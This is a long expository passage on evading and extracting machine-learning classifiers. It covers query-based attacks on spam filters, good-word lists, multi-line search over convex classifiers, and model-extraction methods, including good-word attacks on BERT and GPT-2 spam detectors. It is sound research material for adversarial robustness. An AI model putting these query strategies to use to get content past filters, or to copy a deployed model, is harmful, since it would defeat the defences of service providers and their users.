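| Dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Dictionary | Maximum entropy | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| 1,000 common | Naive Bayes | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| 1,000 common | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
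| 1,000 random | Naive Bayes | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| 1,000 random | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The evasions were much closer to optimal than the theorem guarantees. For every filter and word list, the worst evasion changed 1.5 times as many words as the optimal one. Cutting the list from 23,000 words to 1,000 reduced the median number of queries by about 90% and required changing only a few more words. The attacker therefore gains little from knowing most of the filter's vocabulary.

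These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker never found a sign witness (16.3 percent for naive Bayes and 27.6 percent for maximum entropy). In those runs, features outside the message body, such as the subject line, probably decided the class whatever the body contained. Lowd and Meek think a real spammer could get around this by editing the subject or starting from a different pair of messages, but they did not test it.

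The number of queries is a more serious obstacle. Even the combination that needed the fewest queries took a median of 9,000 test emails to disguise a single message, and the dictionary attack on naive Bayes took 261,000. Lowd and Meek acknowledge that they designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse, not to save queries.

### Good words

A spammer usually has more than one message to send and would prefer one list of words that works for all of them. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, a companion study by Lowd and Meek on the same Hotmail data, looked for such lists. A good word is one the filter associates with legitimate mail, so adding it lowers a message's score. To compare attacks, Lowd and Meek calculated how many words from each list were needed to get half of the blocked spam past the filter.

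Some of the attacks used no queries. Adding random dictionary words backfired, because spammers had already been doing this and the filters had learned to associate such words with spam. Common English words helped, but it took between 845 and 2,110 of them, depending on the filter and the source of the words. Words that are common in ordinary text but rare in spam worked far better. With the best list for each filter, it took 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. The list from Reuters news articles was the best against naive Bayes but the worst against maximum entropy.

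A spammer who can query the filter can do better. In the simpler attack, First-N, the spammer first finds two messages that differ by one word and fall on opposite sides of the boundary. The spammer then tests dictionary words individually by adding each one to the message that the filter barely flags. Any word that gets the message through is a good word, and the attack stops once the spammer has enough of them.

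A second attack, Best-N, also ranks the good words by comparing them with spammy words. The spammer adds one spammy word and one good word to the barely flagged message. If the message passes, the good word outweighs the spammy one. Repeating this with different spammy words separates the strongest good words from the rest.

| Attack | Naive Bayes: words needed (queries) | Maximum entropy: words needed (queries) |
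|---|---|---|
| Best list without queries | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First-N | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best-N | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

First-N needed far fewer queries than the median dictionary attack in the earlier experiment, which sought a near-minimal disguise for one message, and the spammer can reuse the list First-N produces. Whether Best-N's extra queries are worthwhile depends on the size of the campaign. Lowd and Meek suggest that sending 100,000 test emails would be reasonable to get 10 million messages through, while even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

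The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes but easier to fool once the attacker could query it. At the same rate of false alarms, it missed 31 percent less spam, but it relied on some very large weights. Its strongest good word alone could provide 63 percent of the reduction in score that the median blocked spam needed, compared with 13 percent for naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek retrained the filter to favour smaller weights, the attacks needed 60 to 100 percent more words, but it was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes.

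All of these attacks assume that the filter stays the same. Lowd and Meek also tested the effect of retraining it. They added as many as 100 good words from a list of 1,000 to each spam message, and the original filters then blocked between 63 and almost 100 percent less spam than before. After they retrained the filters on messages modified this way, the same attacks had almost no effect. However, the spammer in this test kept using the old list instead of searching for new words. The defence works only if the provider can retrain faster than spammers can search, which Lowd and Meek say they "assume (and hope!)".

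Good words can also help spam evade newer filters. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, fine-tuned the language models BERT and GPT-2 to detect spam. They searched for good words on a different filter, a support vector machine they had trained themselves. They altered the word features of spam messages until that filter passed them, and noted which words had changed the most and appeared only in legitimate mail. Adding these words to spam, either loose or in sentences, also helped it get past the language models, though Tang and Li had not used those models to find the words. But they let the models read only the first 32 tokens (words or parts of words) of a message, so words added near the start could push the spam itself past that limit. The attack may work less well on a filter that reads the whole message.

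## Finding an evasive input without learning the boundary

Curved decision boundaries can be much harder to reconstruct than linear ones. Rademacher and Goyal proved in 2009 that learning a convex set from membership queries can take exponentially many queries in the number of features. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) showed that for a broad family of classifiers, a polynomial number of queries is enough for near-optimal evasion, even where learning the boundary would take exponentially many. The 2012 version of *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson and colleagues) gave fuller proofs and covered more cost functions. All of these results assume continuous features.

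### Convex-inducing classifiers

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, which is true of a solid ball but not of a ring. A classifier is convex-inducing if either the set of inputs it flags or the set it passes is convex. Both sets are convex for a linear filter.

Many anomaly detectors belong to the family because they pass whatever resembles normal data and flag everything else. One type draws a sphere around the normal data. Another fits a single-peaked probability density and flags inputs where the density is too low. The set of inputs it passes is convex if the density is log-concave, as a bell curve is. Nelson and colleagues also include detectors that use principal component analysis to flag network traffic that deviates too far from its usual patterns. Filters with a quadratic score, xᵀAx + bᵀx + c, belong to the family if xᵀAx never changes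 sign.

Combinations of linear rules can qualify too. The set of flagged inputs is convex if the detector flags an input only when every rule fires, and the set of passed inputs is convex if any one rule is enough to flag it. A majority vote among three rules usually makes neither set convex, and the same is generally true of neural networks.

An attacker can use the faster method below only if the flagged set is convex. For the anomaly detectors just described, the passed set is the convex one.

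### Testing a whole ball by its corners

Suppose the flagged set is convex and the attacker's cost is the weighted ℓ1 cost. The inputs that cost at most C form a ball around the target, which is a diamond in two dimensions. The ball's corners are the inputs reached by moving a single feature d up or down by C/c_d, so with D features there are 2D corners.

The filter flags every input in the ball exactly when it flags all 2D corners. One half of this is immediate, because the corners belong to the ball. For the other half, take any input x that costs exactly C, and let

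α_d = c_d |x_d − x_d^A| / C

be the share of the cost that x spends on feature d. These shares add up to 1, and x is the average of the corners weighted by them, taking for each feature the corner on the side to which x moved it. A convex set contains every weighted average of its points, so if the filter flags those corners, it also flags x. An input that costs less than C lies on the line between the target and some input that costs exactly C. The filter flags both ends of that line, and therefore everything on it.

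In the running example, the target is (5, 5) and changing features 1 and 2 costs 2 and 1 per unit, respectively. Lowering feature 1 by 2 and feature 2 by 4 gives (3, 1), which costs 8, with 4 for each feature. This point is halfway between the corners (1, 5) and (5, −3), which also cost 8. The filter passes (3, 1), so it must pass at least one of the corners, and it passes (1, 5).

Some change to a single feature therefore always evades a convex flagged set at the minimum ℓ1 cost. Lowd and Meek had shown this for linear filters. A curved boundary has no weights to compare, but the attacker can try all 2D possibilities, raising or lowering each of the D features.

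### Multi-line search

The attacker starts with an upper bound C⁻ on the minimal adversarial cost (MAC), taken from the passed example, and a lower bound C⁺. For any cost C in between, the corner test shows whether C is a new lower or upper bound. If the filter flags all 2D corners at cost C, the MAC is at least C. If any corner passes, the MAC is at most C, and the attacker has an input that evades the filter at that cost.

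Because the goal is to bring the ratio of the bounds down to 1 + ε, the attacker always tests their geometric mean, √(C⁻·C⁺). Each test halves the logarithm of the ratio, so the number of tests is L_ε from the definition of searchability, or L for short. Each test takes at most 2D queries, so the search takes at most 2DL. Nelson and colleagues call the method multi-line search because the queries lie along lines that radiate from the target.

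Two rules reduce the number of queries. The attacker stops testing a cost as soon as one corner passes, since that sets the upper bound. The attacker also drops every direction whose corner the filter has just flagged at that cost. By convexity, the filter flags everything between the target and such a corner, so the direction contains no passing input with a lower cost than the one already found.

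The attacker could keep querying after a corner passes, in the hope of dropping more directions. Nelson and colleagues advise against this because they plan for the worst case, an opponent who prolongs the search by making up answers during the attack while keeping them consistent with some convex flagged set. This opponent would pass all the remaining corners at that cost, so the extra queries would not drop any directions.

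For example, suppose the attacker wants to evade the filter with weights (4, 1) and threshold 13. The passed example is (0, 0), which costs 15, and the attacker knows the filter flags everything that costs 1 or less. With ε = 0.2, L is 4, so the search takes at most 16 queries. At each cost, the attacker tries lowering feature 1 first.

| Cost tested | Answers | Queries | Bounds on the MAC afterwards |
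|---|---|---|---|
| 3.87 | All four corners flagged | 4 | 3.87 to 15 |
| 7.62 | Lowering feature 1 passes | 1 | 3.87 to 7.62 |
| 5.43 | All four corners flagged | 4 | 5.43 to 7.62 |
| 6.44 | Lowering feature 1 passes | 1 | 5.43 to 6.44 |

The last two bounds differ by a factor of 1.18, so the search stops. After 10 queries, the attacker has the input (1.78, 5) at a cost of 6.44, about 7 percent above the true minimum of 6, and still doesn't know where most of the boundary lies.

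The search would also have taken 10 queries if the attacker had tried lowering feature 1 last. The attacker would have needed four queries at cost 7.62 instead of one, but the first three would have been flagged, ruling out the other directions and leaving only one query each at costs 5.43 and 6.44.

For linear filters, Nelson and colleagues suggest moving each feature only towards its value in the passed example, which can halve the number of directions to search. In this run, that would leave only the two directions that lower a feature, and the search would take six queries. But this shortcut can miss the best evasion. If the passed example were (6, −20), which scores 4, the attacker would try only raising feature 1 and lowering feature 2. The best evasion lowers feature 1, so the search would end near a cost of 12.

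An attacker who doesn't have a lower bound can find one by testing rapidly falling costs. Nelson and colleagues test the upper bound divided by 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on, moving to the next cost when a corner passes and stopping when the filter flags every corner. In the example, lowering feature 1 passes at cost 7.5 and the filter flags all four corners at 3.75, so five queries are enough. In general, this takes on the order of L + D queries. An attacker who has no passed example can instead test rapidly rising costs until a corner passes.

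### Fewer queries with K-step search

Multi-line search works best when the flagged set is elongated and the boundary is much closer to the target in one direction than in the others. A single corner that passes can eliminate most of the other directions. If the boundary is about equally far away in every direction, the attacker eliminates few of them and must recheck the rest each time the lower bound rises.

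An attacker could instead finish the binary search in one direction before trying the next. If the flagged set is round, this takes L queries for the first direction and about one for each of the others, to confirm that it offers no closer evasive input. But if the set is elongated, each new direction may be better than the last and need its own binary search, so the total can again be on the order of DL.

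Nelson and colleagues combine the two approaches in K-step multi-line search. In each round, the attacker picks one direction and takes K steps of binary search along it. These give a candidate lower bound, the highest cost so far at which the filter flags that direction. The attacker then queries the other directions at this cost, with one of two outcomes:

- The filter flags all of them. The candidate is then a true lower bound, and the round has made K steps of progress. This can happen at most ⌈L/K⌉ times, and each such round takes K queries plus one for each remaining direction.
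- One of them passes. The candidate becomes an upper bound instead, and the attacker drops every direction in which the filter flagged it, including the one just searched. Every such round eliminates at least one direction, so there are fewer of these rounds than there are directions.

Adding up the queries for the 2D directions gives a total of at most

L + (⌈L/K⌉ + K + 1) · 2D.

A small K requires many rounds of checking all the directions, while a large K wastes more queries each time a candidate fails. Setting K = ⌈√L⌉ balances the two best and reduces the total to the order of L + √L·D queries. Lowd and Meek's reconstruction of a linear filter takes on the order of L·D, so the newer search has a better guarantee, and it also covers a much larger family of classifiers.

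The improvement is modest unless the attacker wants high precision. For L below 8, the formula gives no better guarantee than 2DL. If the starting bounds differ by a factor of 10, L reaches 8 only at a tolerance of about 1 percent. With 100 features and L = 8, the guaranteed maximum falls from 1,600 queries to 1,408, and with L = 16 it falls from 3,200 to 1,816.

### No method can do much better

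Nelson and colleagues also proved that for a convex flagged set, every method needs at least the larger of D and L queries in the worst case. This holds for any convex cost function, as long as the starting bounds don't already meet the desired tolerance.

For the first part, suppose the filter flags every input that costs less than C⁻, and the attacker has made fewer than D queries. In three dimensions, the attacker has made at most two queries, and some plane always passes through both of them and the target. In D dimensions, the queries and the target all lie on a flat surface with D − 1 dimensions. In the direction perpendicular to that surface, the attacker knows only the initial lower bound, C⁺. The flagged set may extend to C⁻ in every direction, or it may be a flat shape that extends no further than C⁺ in the perpendicular direction. Both shapes are convex and would produce the same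 answers, but no input is near-optimal for both, so the attacker can't stop yet.

The second part uses an opponent who makes up the answers to the attacker's queries. Whatever cost the attacker tries, the opponent can answer so that the logarithm of the ratio between the bounds shrinks by at most half. The attacker therefore needs at least L queries to close the gap.

The lower bound is therefore of order L + D, and K-step search comes within a factor of about √L of it. In *Classifier Evasion*, Nelson and colleagues listed closing this gap as an open problem. The gap makes little practical difference because L grows so slowly. Even if the starting bounds differ by a factor of a million and the tolerance is 1 percent, L is only 11.

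### When the passed set is convex

If the passed set is convex instead, the corner test can give the wrong answer. Suppose the target is (0, 0), each unit of change adds 1 to the cost, and the detector passes only inputs inside a circle of radius 1 around (3, 3). The lowest-cost input that passes is roughly (2.3, 2.3), at a cost of 4.59. Every corner lies on one of the axes, and the circle touches neither axis, so the detector would flag all four corners at every cost. Multi-line search would then wrongly treat each of those costs as a new lower bound.

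To evade this detector, an attacker has to change both features at once, in roughly the right proportion. This is typical of anomaly detectors, since an input that is unusual in many ways may still look unusual after any single change.

Nelson and colleagues solve this case with a randomised version of the ellipsoid method, which Bertsimas and Vempala published in 2004. The outer loop is still a binary search on cost, but the attacker now has to find out whether the passed set and the cost ball overlap. The attacker can compute everything about the cost ball, but can explore the passed set only through queries.

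The attacker starts with a region that contains any possible overlap, namely the part of the passed set within a certain distance of the passed example. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Draw random points, spread evenly over the region.
2. If any of them costs C or less, stop, because the sets overlap and C is a new upper bound.
3. Otherwise, average half of the points to estimate the centre of the region.
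4. Cut the region in two with a plane through this centre, angled so that everything on the far side costs more than the centre does. Discard the far side.

In the example, the estimated centre is near (3, 3), and the first cut keeps the half of the circle where x₁ + x₂ is at most about 6. Choosing the cut takes no queries, because its angle depends only on the cost function.

With high probability, each cut leaves at most two thirds of the volume. Nelson and colleagues assume that the passed set contains some ball of radius r. If the passed example has cost R, then after roughly D·log(R/r) cuts without success, the attacker can conclude that the sets almost certainly don't overlap, and C becomes a new lower bound.

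The attacker uses most of the queries to draw the random points, with a random walk called hit-and-run. From a point in the region, the attacker draws a line in a random direction and picks a random point on it. If the detector flags the new point, the attacker shortens the line and tries again. After about D³ steps, the walk is almost equally likely to be anywhere in the region, wherever it started.

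The walk makes slow progress if the region is long and thin, because most random directions soon run into the side. Nelson and colleagues therefore have the attacker choose directions based on earlier sample points, which are spread out along the region's longer dimensions. Preparing the first set of points takes about D⁴ queries.

The search makes about D cuts, each cut needs about D random points, and each point needs about D³ steps, so the total is about D⁵ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 features, that is 10 billion queries. The total is polynomial in D, so the family counts as searchable, but no spammer could send that many test messages. With the same number of features and L = 5, multi-line search on a convex flagged set needs at most 1,000 queries.

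### From D⁵ queries to D²

Nelson and colleagues also asked whether a deterministic method could handle all convex-inducing classifiers with a polynomial number of queries. Multi-line search is already deterministic, so the question remains only for classifiers whose passed set is convex. In that case, the attacker must minimise a convex function over a convex set that can be explored only through membership queries, which is a standard problem in optimisation.

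Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver had solved this problem in the 1980s. Their theorem, restated in *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), gives a polynomial algorithm that requires knowing one ball inside the set and another that encloses it. It uses no random sampling, so it answers the question for attackers who know a ball of inputs that pass. But the algorithm is far too slow to use. In *Efficient Convex Optimization with Membership Oracles*, Lee, Sidford and Vempala (2017) estimate that it needs at least D¹⁰ queries. They also note that random-walk methods from 2006 had already reduced this to D^4.5, slightly below the figure for the evasion attack.

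Lee and colleagues reduced the number of queries to about D². Their method also cuts away parts of the space, but it finds each cut by measuring how the boundary of the passed set tilts. The attacker picks a starting point near the centre of the known ball and uses binary search to measure the distance to the boundary in the direction of a flagged point. Repeating the measurement from a pair of slightly shifted starting points for each feature shows how this distance changes. From these changes, the attacker can calculate a plane with the flagged point on one side and, up to a small error, the whole passed set on the other. Each plane takes about D queries, and an existing optimisation method needs about D planes.

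The guarantee differs slightly from near-optimal evasion. The final point may lie just outside the passed set, and the error in its cost is a fraction of the range of costs within the set. An attacker can correct for both by requesting more precision and moving the point slightly towards the centre of the known ball. The extra precision adds only logarithmic factors to the number of queries, though D² already omits other such factors. For 100 features, D² is 10,000 and D⁵ is 10 billion.

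Lee and colleagues suspected that this was close to the best possible, and Vempala (2026) proved it in *A Nearly Quadratic Lower Bound for Linear Optimization over Convex Bodies*. Even a randomised algorithm needs on the order of D²/log²D membership queries in the worst case to find the maximum of a linear function over a convex set to within a factor of two. The previous lower bound was of order D.

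The hard cases are slanted boxes that are very long in one hidden direction. Vempala considers two boxes that are identical except that one is three times as long as the other in that direction. Only a query that lands in the extra length can tell them apart, so the attacker has to query in almost exactly the right direction. The walls of the box are oriented at random, so the attacker has to gather information about nearly all of them to find that direction.

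Vempala's theorem is about linear functions, but it also limits evasion. An ℓ1 cost is linear when each feature moves in only one direction from the target, as happens if the target is far enough from the box. A near-optimal evasion would then reveal the length of the box, provided the tolerance ε is small enough. The ε needed for this argument shrinks as the number of features grows, so the argument doesn't rule out a faster method for an attacker who is content to come within, say, 10 percent of the MAC.

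### Other ways to measure cost

The corner test depends on the ℓ1 cost, whose ball has only 2D corners. Under the ℓ2 cost, the ball is round and has no corners at all. Nelson and colleagues proved that for a convex flagged set and ℓ2 cost, any method needs at least

( (1+ε)² / ((1+ε)² − 1) )^((D−2)/2)

queries in the worst case. For any fixed ε, this number grows exponentially with D. With 102 features, it is about 10³⁸ for a tolerance of 10 percent. Even an attacker who is willing to pay twice the minimum (ε = 1) needs about 1.8 million queries.

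In the worst case, the filter flags exactly the inputs within a distance C⁻ of the target, which form a ball. If the attacker queries only points inside the ball, all of them are flagged, and the attacker can be sure only that the filter flags every weighted average of those points. These averages form a many-sided shape inside the ball. If there is a large gap between the directions the attacker has tried, the shape has a flat side there that comes much closer to the target than C⁻. As far as the attacker knows, the real boundary could follow this flat side, in which case an input much closer to the target would evade the filter.

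To exclude this possibility, the attacker has to try enough directions that every possible direction is within an angle φ of one of them, where cos φ = 1/(1+ε). For a tolerance of 10 percent, φ is about 25 degrees, and in two dimensions eight directions are enough. But Nelson and colleagues, adapting a result from Wyner's work on error-correcting codes, show that covering a sphere in D dimensions takes at least (1/sin φ)^(D−2) caps of angular radius φ. Substituting for φ gives the formula above.

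The result applies to the family as a whole, so some members may still be easy to evade. A linear filter is one, because an attacker can reconstruct its boundary. The bound also becomes much weaker at high tolerances. With 102 features, it is only about 360 queries for an attacker who accepts three times the minimum cost. At roughly ten times the minimum, it falls below 2, and the 2D corners are again enough because they guarantee a cost within a factor of √D of the minimum.

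For other ℓp costs with p above 1, Nelson and colleagues proved that the number of queries is exponential if the tolerance is low enough, and that querying the corners is enough if the tolerance is very high. They did not settle the range in between. Costs with p below 1 cause no difficulty when the flagged set is convex, because their balls have the same kind of corners as the ℓ1 ball and curve inwards between them. But these costs are not convex functions, so the cutting method for a convex passed set does not work.

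| Cost | Convex flagged set | Convex passed set |
|---|---|---|
| ℓp, p below 1 | Efficient for any ε, using the corners | Generally hard, with possible exceptions |
| ℓ1 | Efficient for any ε: order L + √L·D | Efficient for any ε: about D⁵, later D² |
| ℓ2 | Exponential for any fixed ε; corners suffice if ε is above √D − 1 | Efficient for any ε, as for ℓ1 |
| Other ℓp, p above 1 | Exponential if ε is below 2^((p−1)/p) − 1; corners suffice if ε is above D^((p−1)/p) − 1 | Efficient for any ε, as for ℓ1 |
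| ℓ∞ (largest single change) | Exponential if ε is below 1; corners suffice if ε is above D − 1 | Efficient for any ε, as for ℓ1 |

The ℓ1 cost is the only one in the table that is tractable whichever set is convex. An attacker who uses it doesn't need to know which set that is, because they can run both searches and keep the lower-cost result.

### Beyond convex sets

Much less is known about classifiers for which neither set is convex. Nelson and colleagues doubted that an efficient method could exist for every classifier whose flagged or passed set is in one piece. Such a set can have many inlets, each with its own local minimum of the cost function, and a local search may settle in the wrong one. If the passed set is in several pieces, a tiny piece could lie right next to the target without any query revealing it. Nelson and colleagues were more hopeful about families with a known structure,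 such as support vector machines with a known kernel. These become linear once the features are transformed, but the cost function may then be hard to minimise.

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, proposed a much broader answer. They prove, without assuming convexity, that if the defender can efficiently learn a classifier from a given family, an attacker can efficiently learn a close copy of it from examples of its decisions. They conclude that reverse engineering is easy in practice, since defenders have to use classifiers they can learn, and that for practical purposes this answers the question of which classifiers are easy to evade.

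However, their theorem is about the copy's accuracy on ordinary data, and the evasive input the attacker most prefers may be one that ordinary data hardly ever contain. The filter that passes only two messages is an extreme case. If both messages are rare, a copy that flags everything is almost perfectly accurate, but it doesn't help an attacker find the preferred one. Near-optimal evasion requires the copy to be accurate at one particular place on the boundary, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

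## How evasion differs from active learning and model extraction

Evasion is a different task from active learning and from copying a classifier by model extraction, though the queries can look identical. An active learner chooses which labels to request, usually because labels are expensive, and uses them to build an accurate classifier.

| | Near-optimal evasion | Active learning | Model extraction |
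|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | One passed input that costs little more than the minimum | An accurate classifier from few labels | A copy of one particular classifier |
| Measure of success | The input's cost relative to the MAC | Usually the share of new data that the classifier gets wrong | Accuracy on the task, or agreement with the original |
| Allowed queries | Any point in feature space | Any point, or only points from real data | Any input the service accepts |
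| Role of a data distribution | None | Usually defines the error, and often supplies the queries | Defines accuracy and agreement, unless the copy must match everywhere |
| Stopping point | The bounds on the MAC are within a factor of 1 + ε | The classifier stops changing, or further labels cost too much | The copy is close enough, or the budget runs out |

Lowd and Meek gave three reasons why their problem was not ordinary learning. The attacker doesn't have to learn the whole decision surface, the inputs aren't drawn from a distribution, and success depends on the attacker's costs. The second reason is the weakest, because some active learners also make up their own inputs and assume no distribution.

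### What ten queries leave unknown

The version space is the set of classifiers in the family that are consistent with all the answers so far, so each informative answer shrinks it. Nelson and colleagues use it to distinguish active learning from evasion. A learner tries to reduce the disagreement among the remaining classifiers, while an evader needs a single input that is near-optimal for all of them, even if they disagree about everything else.

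The 10-query search from the previous section shows the difference. The filter had weights (4, 1) and a threshold of 13, the target was (5, 5), and the search ended at (1.78, 5), at a cost of 6.44. Suppose the attacker knows that the filter is linear. Two numbers then describe it completely. One is r, the second weight divided by the first, which is really 0.25. The other is g, the amount by which the target exceeds the threshold, measured in units of the first weight, which is really 3. The answers restrict them as follows:

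- The filter flags the target when feature 1 falls by 2.72 and passes it when feature 1 falls by 3.22, so g lies between those values.
- The filter still flags the target when feature 2 moves by 5.43 in either direction. The size of r is therefore less than g/5.43, which is at most 0.59.
- The filter passes (0, 0), where both features are 5 lower than in the target. This means that 5 + 5r is at least g, so r is at least −0.46.

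The ratio can therefore still be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.59, so the attacker doesn't know whether raising feature 2 makes a message more or less suspicious. The boundaries at the two extremes differ in direction by about 55 degrees. The attacker also can't be sure which feature gives the lowest-cost evasion, because feature 2 would be better if the ratio were above 0.5.

None of this affects the evasion, because every filter still in the version space flags all inputs that cost less than 5.43 and passes (1.78, 5). The cost of (1.78, 5) is therefore within 20 percent of the minimum cost of evading each of them.

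A learner would keep querying, choosing a point on which the remaining filters disagree, such as (5, −5). The filter flags this point, which lowers the largest possible ratio from 0.59 to 0.32. The same query would not help the evader, because it leaves the bounds on the MAC unchanged.

### Why convex sets are hard to learn

With two features, a learner could finish the job in a few more queries. With many features and a curved boundary, it may never finish. Goyal and Rademacher (2009), in *Learning convex bodies is hard*, proved this for a learner who has to approximate an unknown convex set. The learner may ask membership queries and may also draw random points from inside the set. For an error of ε, measured as a share of the set's volume, it needs at least

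2^Ω(√(D/ε))

queries to succeed more than half the time, where the Ω hides a constant in the exponent. The theorem covers values of ε between 8/D and 1/8.

Goyal and Rademacher's proof starts from the ball of the ℓ1 cost. In three dimensions this is an octahedron, with 6 corners and 8 faces. In n dimensions it has 2n corners but 2ⁿ faces, so with n = 30 there are 60 corners and about a billion faces. They attach a pyramid, or peak, to some of the faces, low enough that the set stays convex whichever faces have one. A query gives information only if it falls inside the space for a peak, and then only about whether that peak is there. After any realistic number of queries, the learner still has no information about almost all the peaks.

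All the peaks together add only 1/(n − 1) to the volume, so a learner could ignore them and be nearly right. Goyal and Rademacher therefore split the features into groups, use a separate peaked shape for each group, and combine the shapes into one set. They choose the combinations with error-correcting codes so that any two of the resulting sets hardly overlap. A learner who gets close to the right set has then identified it exactly. Splitting the features also makes the exponent grow with the square root of D rather than with D.

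An evader does not need to learn how the peaks are arranged. Suppose the set is the flagged region, the target is at its centre, and all features have the same cost to change. The peaks rise from the middle of the faces and never reach past the corners, so the lowest-cost evasion is always just beyond a corner, at the same cost for every arrangement. The corner test from the previous section uses at most 2D queries at each cost, and the input it finds is near-optimal for every arrangement, even though the queries rule none of them out.

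*Kruskal-Katona for convex sets, with applications* (2019) gives an even stronger limit on learning convex sets, for sets that are symmetric about the origin and data from a normal distribution. A learner that makes polynomially many membership queries can beat random guessing by at most order (log D)^(3/2)/√D, which shrinks towards zero as the number of features D grows.

The contrast also holds when the passed set is convex, since about D² queries are enough for evasion. But it depends on the cost function, and an evader facing a convex flagged set has no such advantage under the ℓ2 cost.

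### Active learning with and without real data

A learner that chooses which examples to have labeled can need far fewer labels. Suppose a classifier has one feature and flags every example above some threshold. With randomly chosen examples, a learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels to reduce the error to ε, or around 1,000 for an error of 0.001. If it can choose the examples, it can use binary search and reach the same error with about 10. For linear classifiers with d features, choosing the examples reduces the number of labels from roughly d/ε to roughly d·log(1/ε), provided the data are suitably distributed.

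Chandrasekaran and colleagues distinguish three settings by where the queries come from. In stream-based learning, examples arrive one at a time from the real data, and the learner decides whether to request each label. In pool-based learning, the learner chooses queries from a fixed collection of unlabelled examples. In query synthesis, also called learning with membership queries, the learner may create any input.

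A fixed pool can be a serious restriction. *Active Learning a Convex Body in Low Dimensions* (2019) considers a learner who must determine which of a given set of points lie inside an unknown convex set. If no point lies in the convex hull of the others, any subset could be the points inside, so the learner may have to query every point. A few queries can be enough in easier cases, such as when the unknown set is a triangle, half the points lie on a tiny circle well inside it, and the other half lie on a large circle outside it, regardless of the number of points.

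An attacker with a fixed pool of ready-made messages has a simpler job. They can send the messages in order of increasing cost and stop at the first one that passes. They don't need to know how the filter would classify the rest.

Query synthesis is closer to what attackers do. It is awkward when people supply the labels, because an invented input may mean nothing to them, but a program will classify any input it can read. Without a distribution, the learner needs another measure of error. For yes-or-no features, Chandrasekaran and colleagues mention the share of all possible inputs that the learned classifier gets wrong. For linear classifiers, they use the distance between the learned and true weights after scaling both to length one.

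Neither of these measures includes a target or a cost. Learners also lack the evader's clear stopping rule. According to Chandrasekaran and colleagues, some researchers stop when the learner's results stabilize or its confidence is high, and others stop when another label would cost more than it is worth.

### Copying a model

Research on model extraction grew out of services that sell predictions by the query. Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 that customers could copy these services' models. The attack needs few queries if the service returns scores. A logistic regression model with d features computes a₀ + a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d and converts the result into a probability. The attacker can turn each score into one linear equation in the d + 1 unknown parameters, so d + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to recover them all. For decision trees, Tramèr and colleagues used services that accepted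 incomplete inputs and identified the leaf that each input reached.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues consider services that return only a class. They observe that any query synthesis learner can serve as an extraction attack, with the same number of queries and the same chance of success, because it needs no data of its own. Learners that rely on a stream or pool of data don't transfer so directly, since an attacker may have no suitable data.

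Chandrasekaran and colleagues borrowed existing algorithms to copy models. An algorithm by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had learned linear classifiers in experiments with about 2d·log(1/ε) queries, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues used it to copy most of their linear models for nine cents' worth of queries at Amazon's prices. For support vector machines with curved boundaries, they repeatedly retrained the copy and queried the point closest to its current boundary from a set of random points. This took 5 to 224 times fewer queries than the method of Tramèr and colleagues.

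*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) uses the comparison with active learning to question reported results on model extraction. If extraction is active learning, an attack that copies a complex model with very few queries should also be a breakthrough in active learning. Researchers had reported using around 1,000 queries to copy a small neural network, and around 2,000 to copy a version of the language model BERT that classifies the sentiment of sentences. But active learning research gets less impressive results in these settings. The paper attributes the attacks' success mostly to good data that the attackers already had. If so, such figures overstate how much an attacker can learn from the queries themselves.

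What counts as a good copy depends on why the attacker wants it. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, separate theft, where the attacker wants to use the model without paying to develop it, from reconnaissance, where the copy is preparation for another attack. They define three goals, from easiest to hardest:

- Task accuracy: the copy gives the correct answer as often as possible, whatever the original says.
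- Fidelity: the copy gives the same answer as the original on inputs from some chosen distribution, including the original's mistakes.
- Functional equivalence: the copy gives the same answer as the original on every possible input.

Recovering the original model's exact parameters is generally impossible. In the usual kind of neural network, for example, doubling all the weights into a neuron and halving all the weights out of it doesn't change the network's answers.

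Accuracy and fidelity conflict whenever the original classifier makes mistakes. If a spam filter wrongly flags a newsletter, an accurate copy passes it and a faithful copy flags it. A thief would prefer the accurate copy. But a spammer is looking for spam that the filter mistakenly passes, and an accurate copy would flag those messages.

Extracting a functionally equivalent model can be infeasible even for small networks. Jagielski and colleagues construct a two-layer network of 3k neurons that outputs zero on all but 1 in pᵏ inputs, where p is the number of values each feature can take. Finding the nonzero region takes on the order of pᵏ queries, even with access to scores. For images with 256 levels per pixel and k = 5, a network of 15 neurons would require about a trillion queries. They also prove that deciding whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard, even with access to all the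 weights.

If the hidden region contains the only inputs that evade detection and are close to the attacker's target, the attacker has to find it, just as someone copying the classifier does. If the region is far from the target, the attacker can ignore it, but a copy that lacks it is still not equivalent to the original.

### Recovering a network from its labels

Trained networks are rarely that contrived, and cryptographers have recently made progress on copying them. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) began this line of work with an attack that uses the network's raw scores, and later attacks use only the predicted class.

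They exploit the shape of the decision boundary. In a ReLU network, each neuron outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive, and zero otherwise. As long as no neuron switches between the two states, the network behaves like a linear function. The decision boundary therefore consists of flat pieces, and it bends where a neuron switches on or off. The attack goes roughly as follows:

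1. Take two inputs of different classes and use binary search to find a boundary point between them.
2. Measure the tilt of the boundary there, and follow the flat piece until it bends.
3. Measure the tilt on the other side of the bend, and repeat the process from other starting points to collect many bends.
4. Group the bends that belong to the same neuron. Together they determine its weights, except for the sign.
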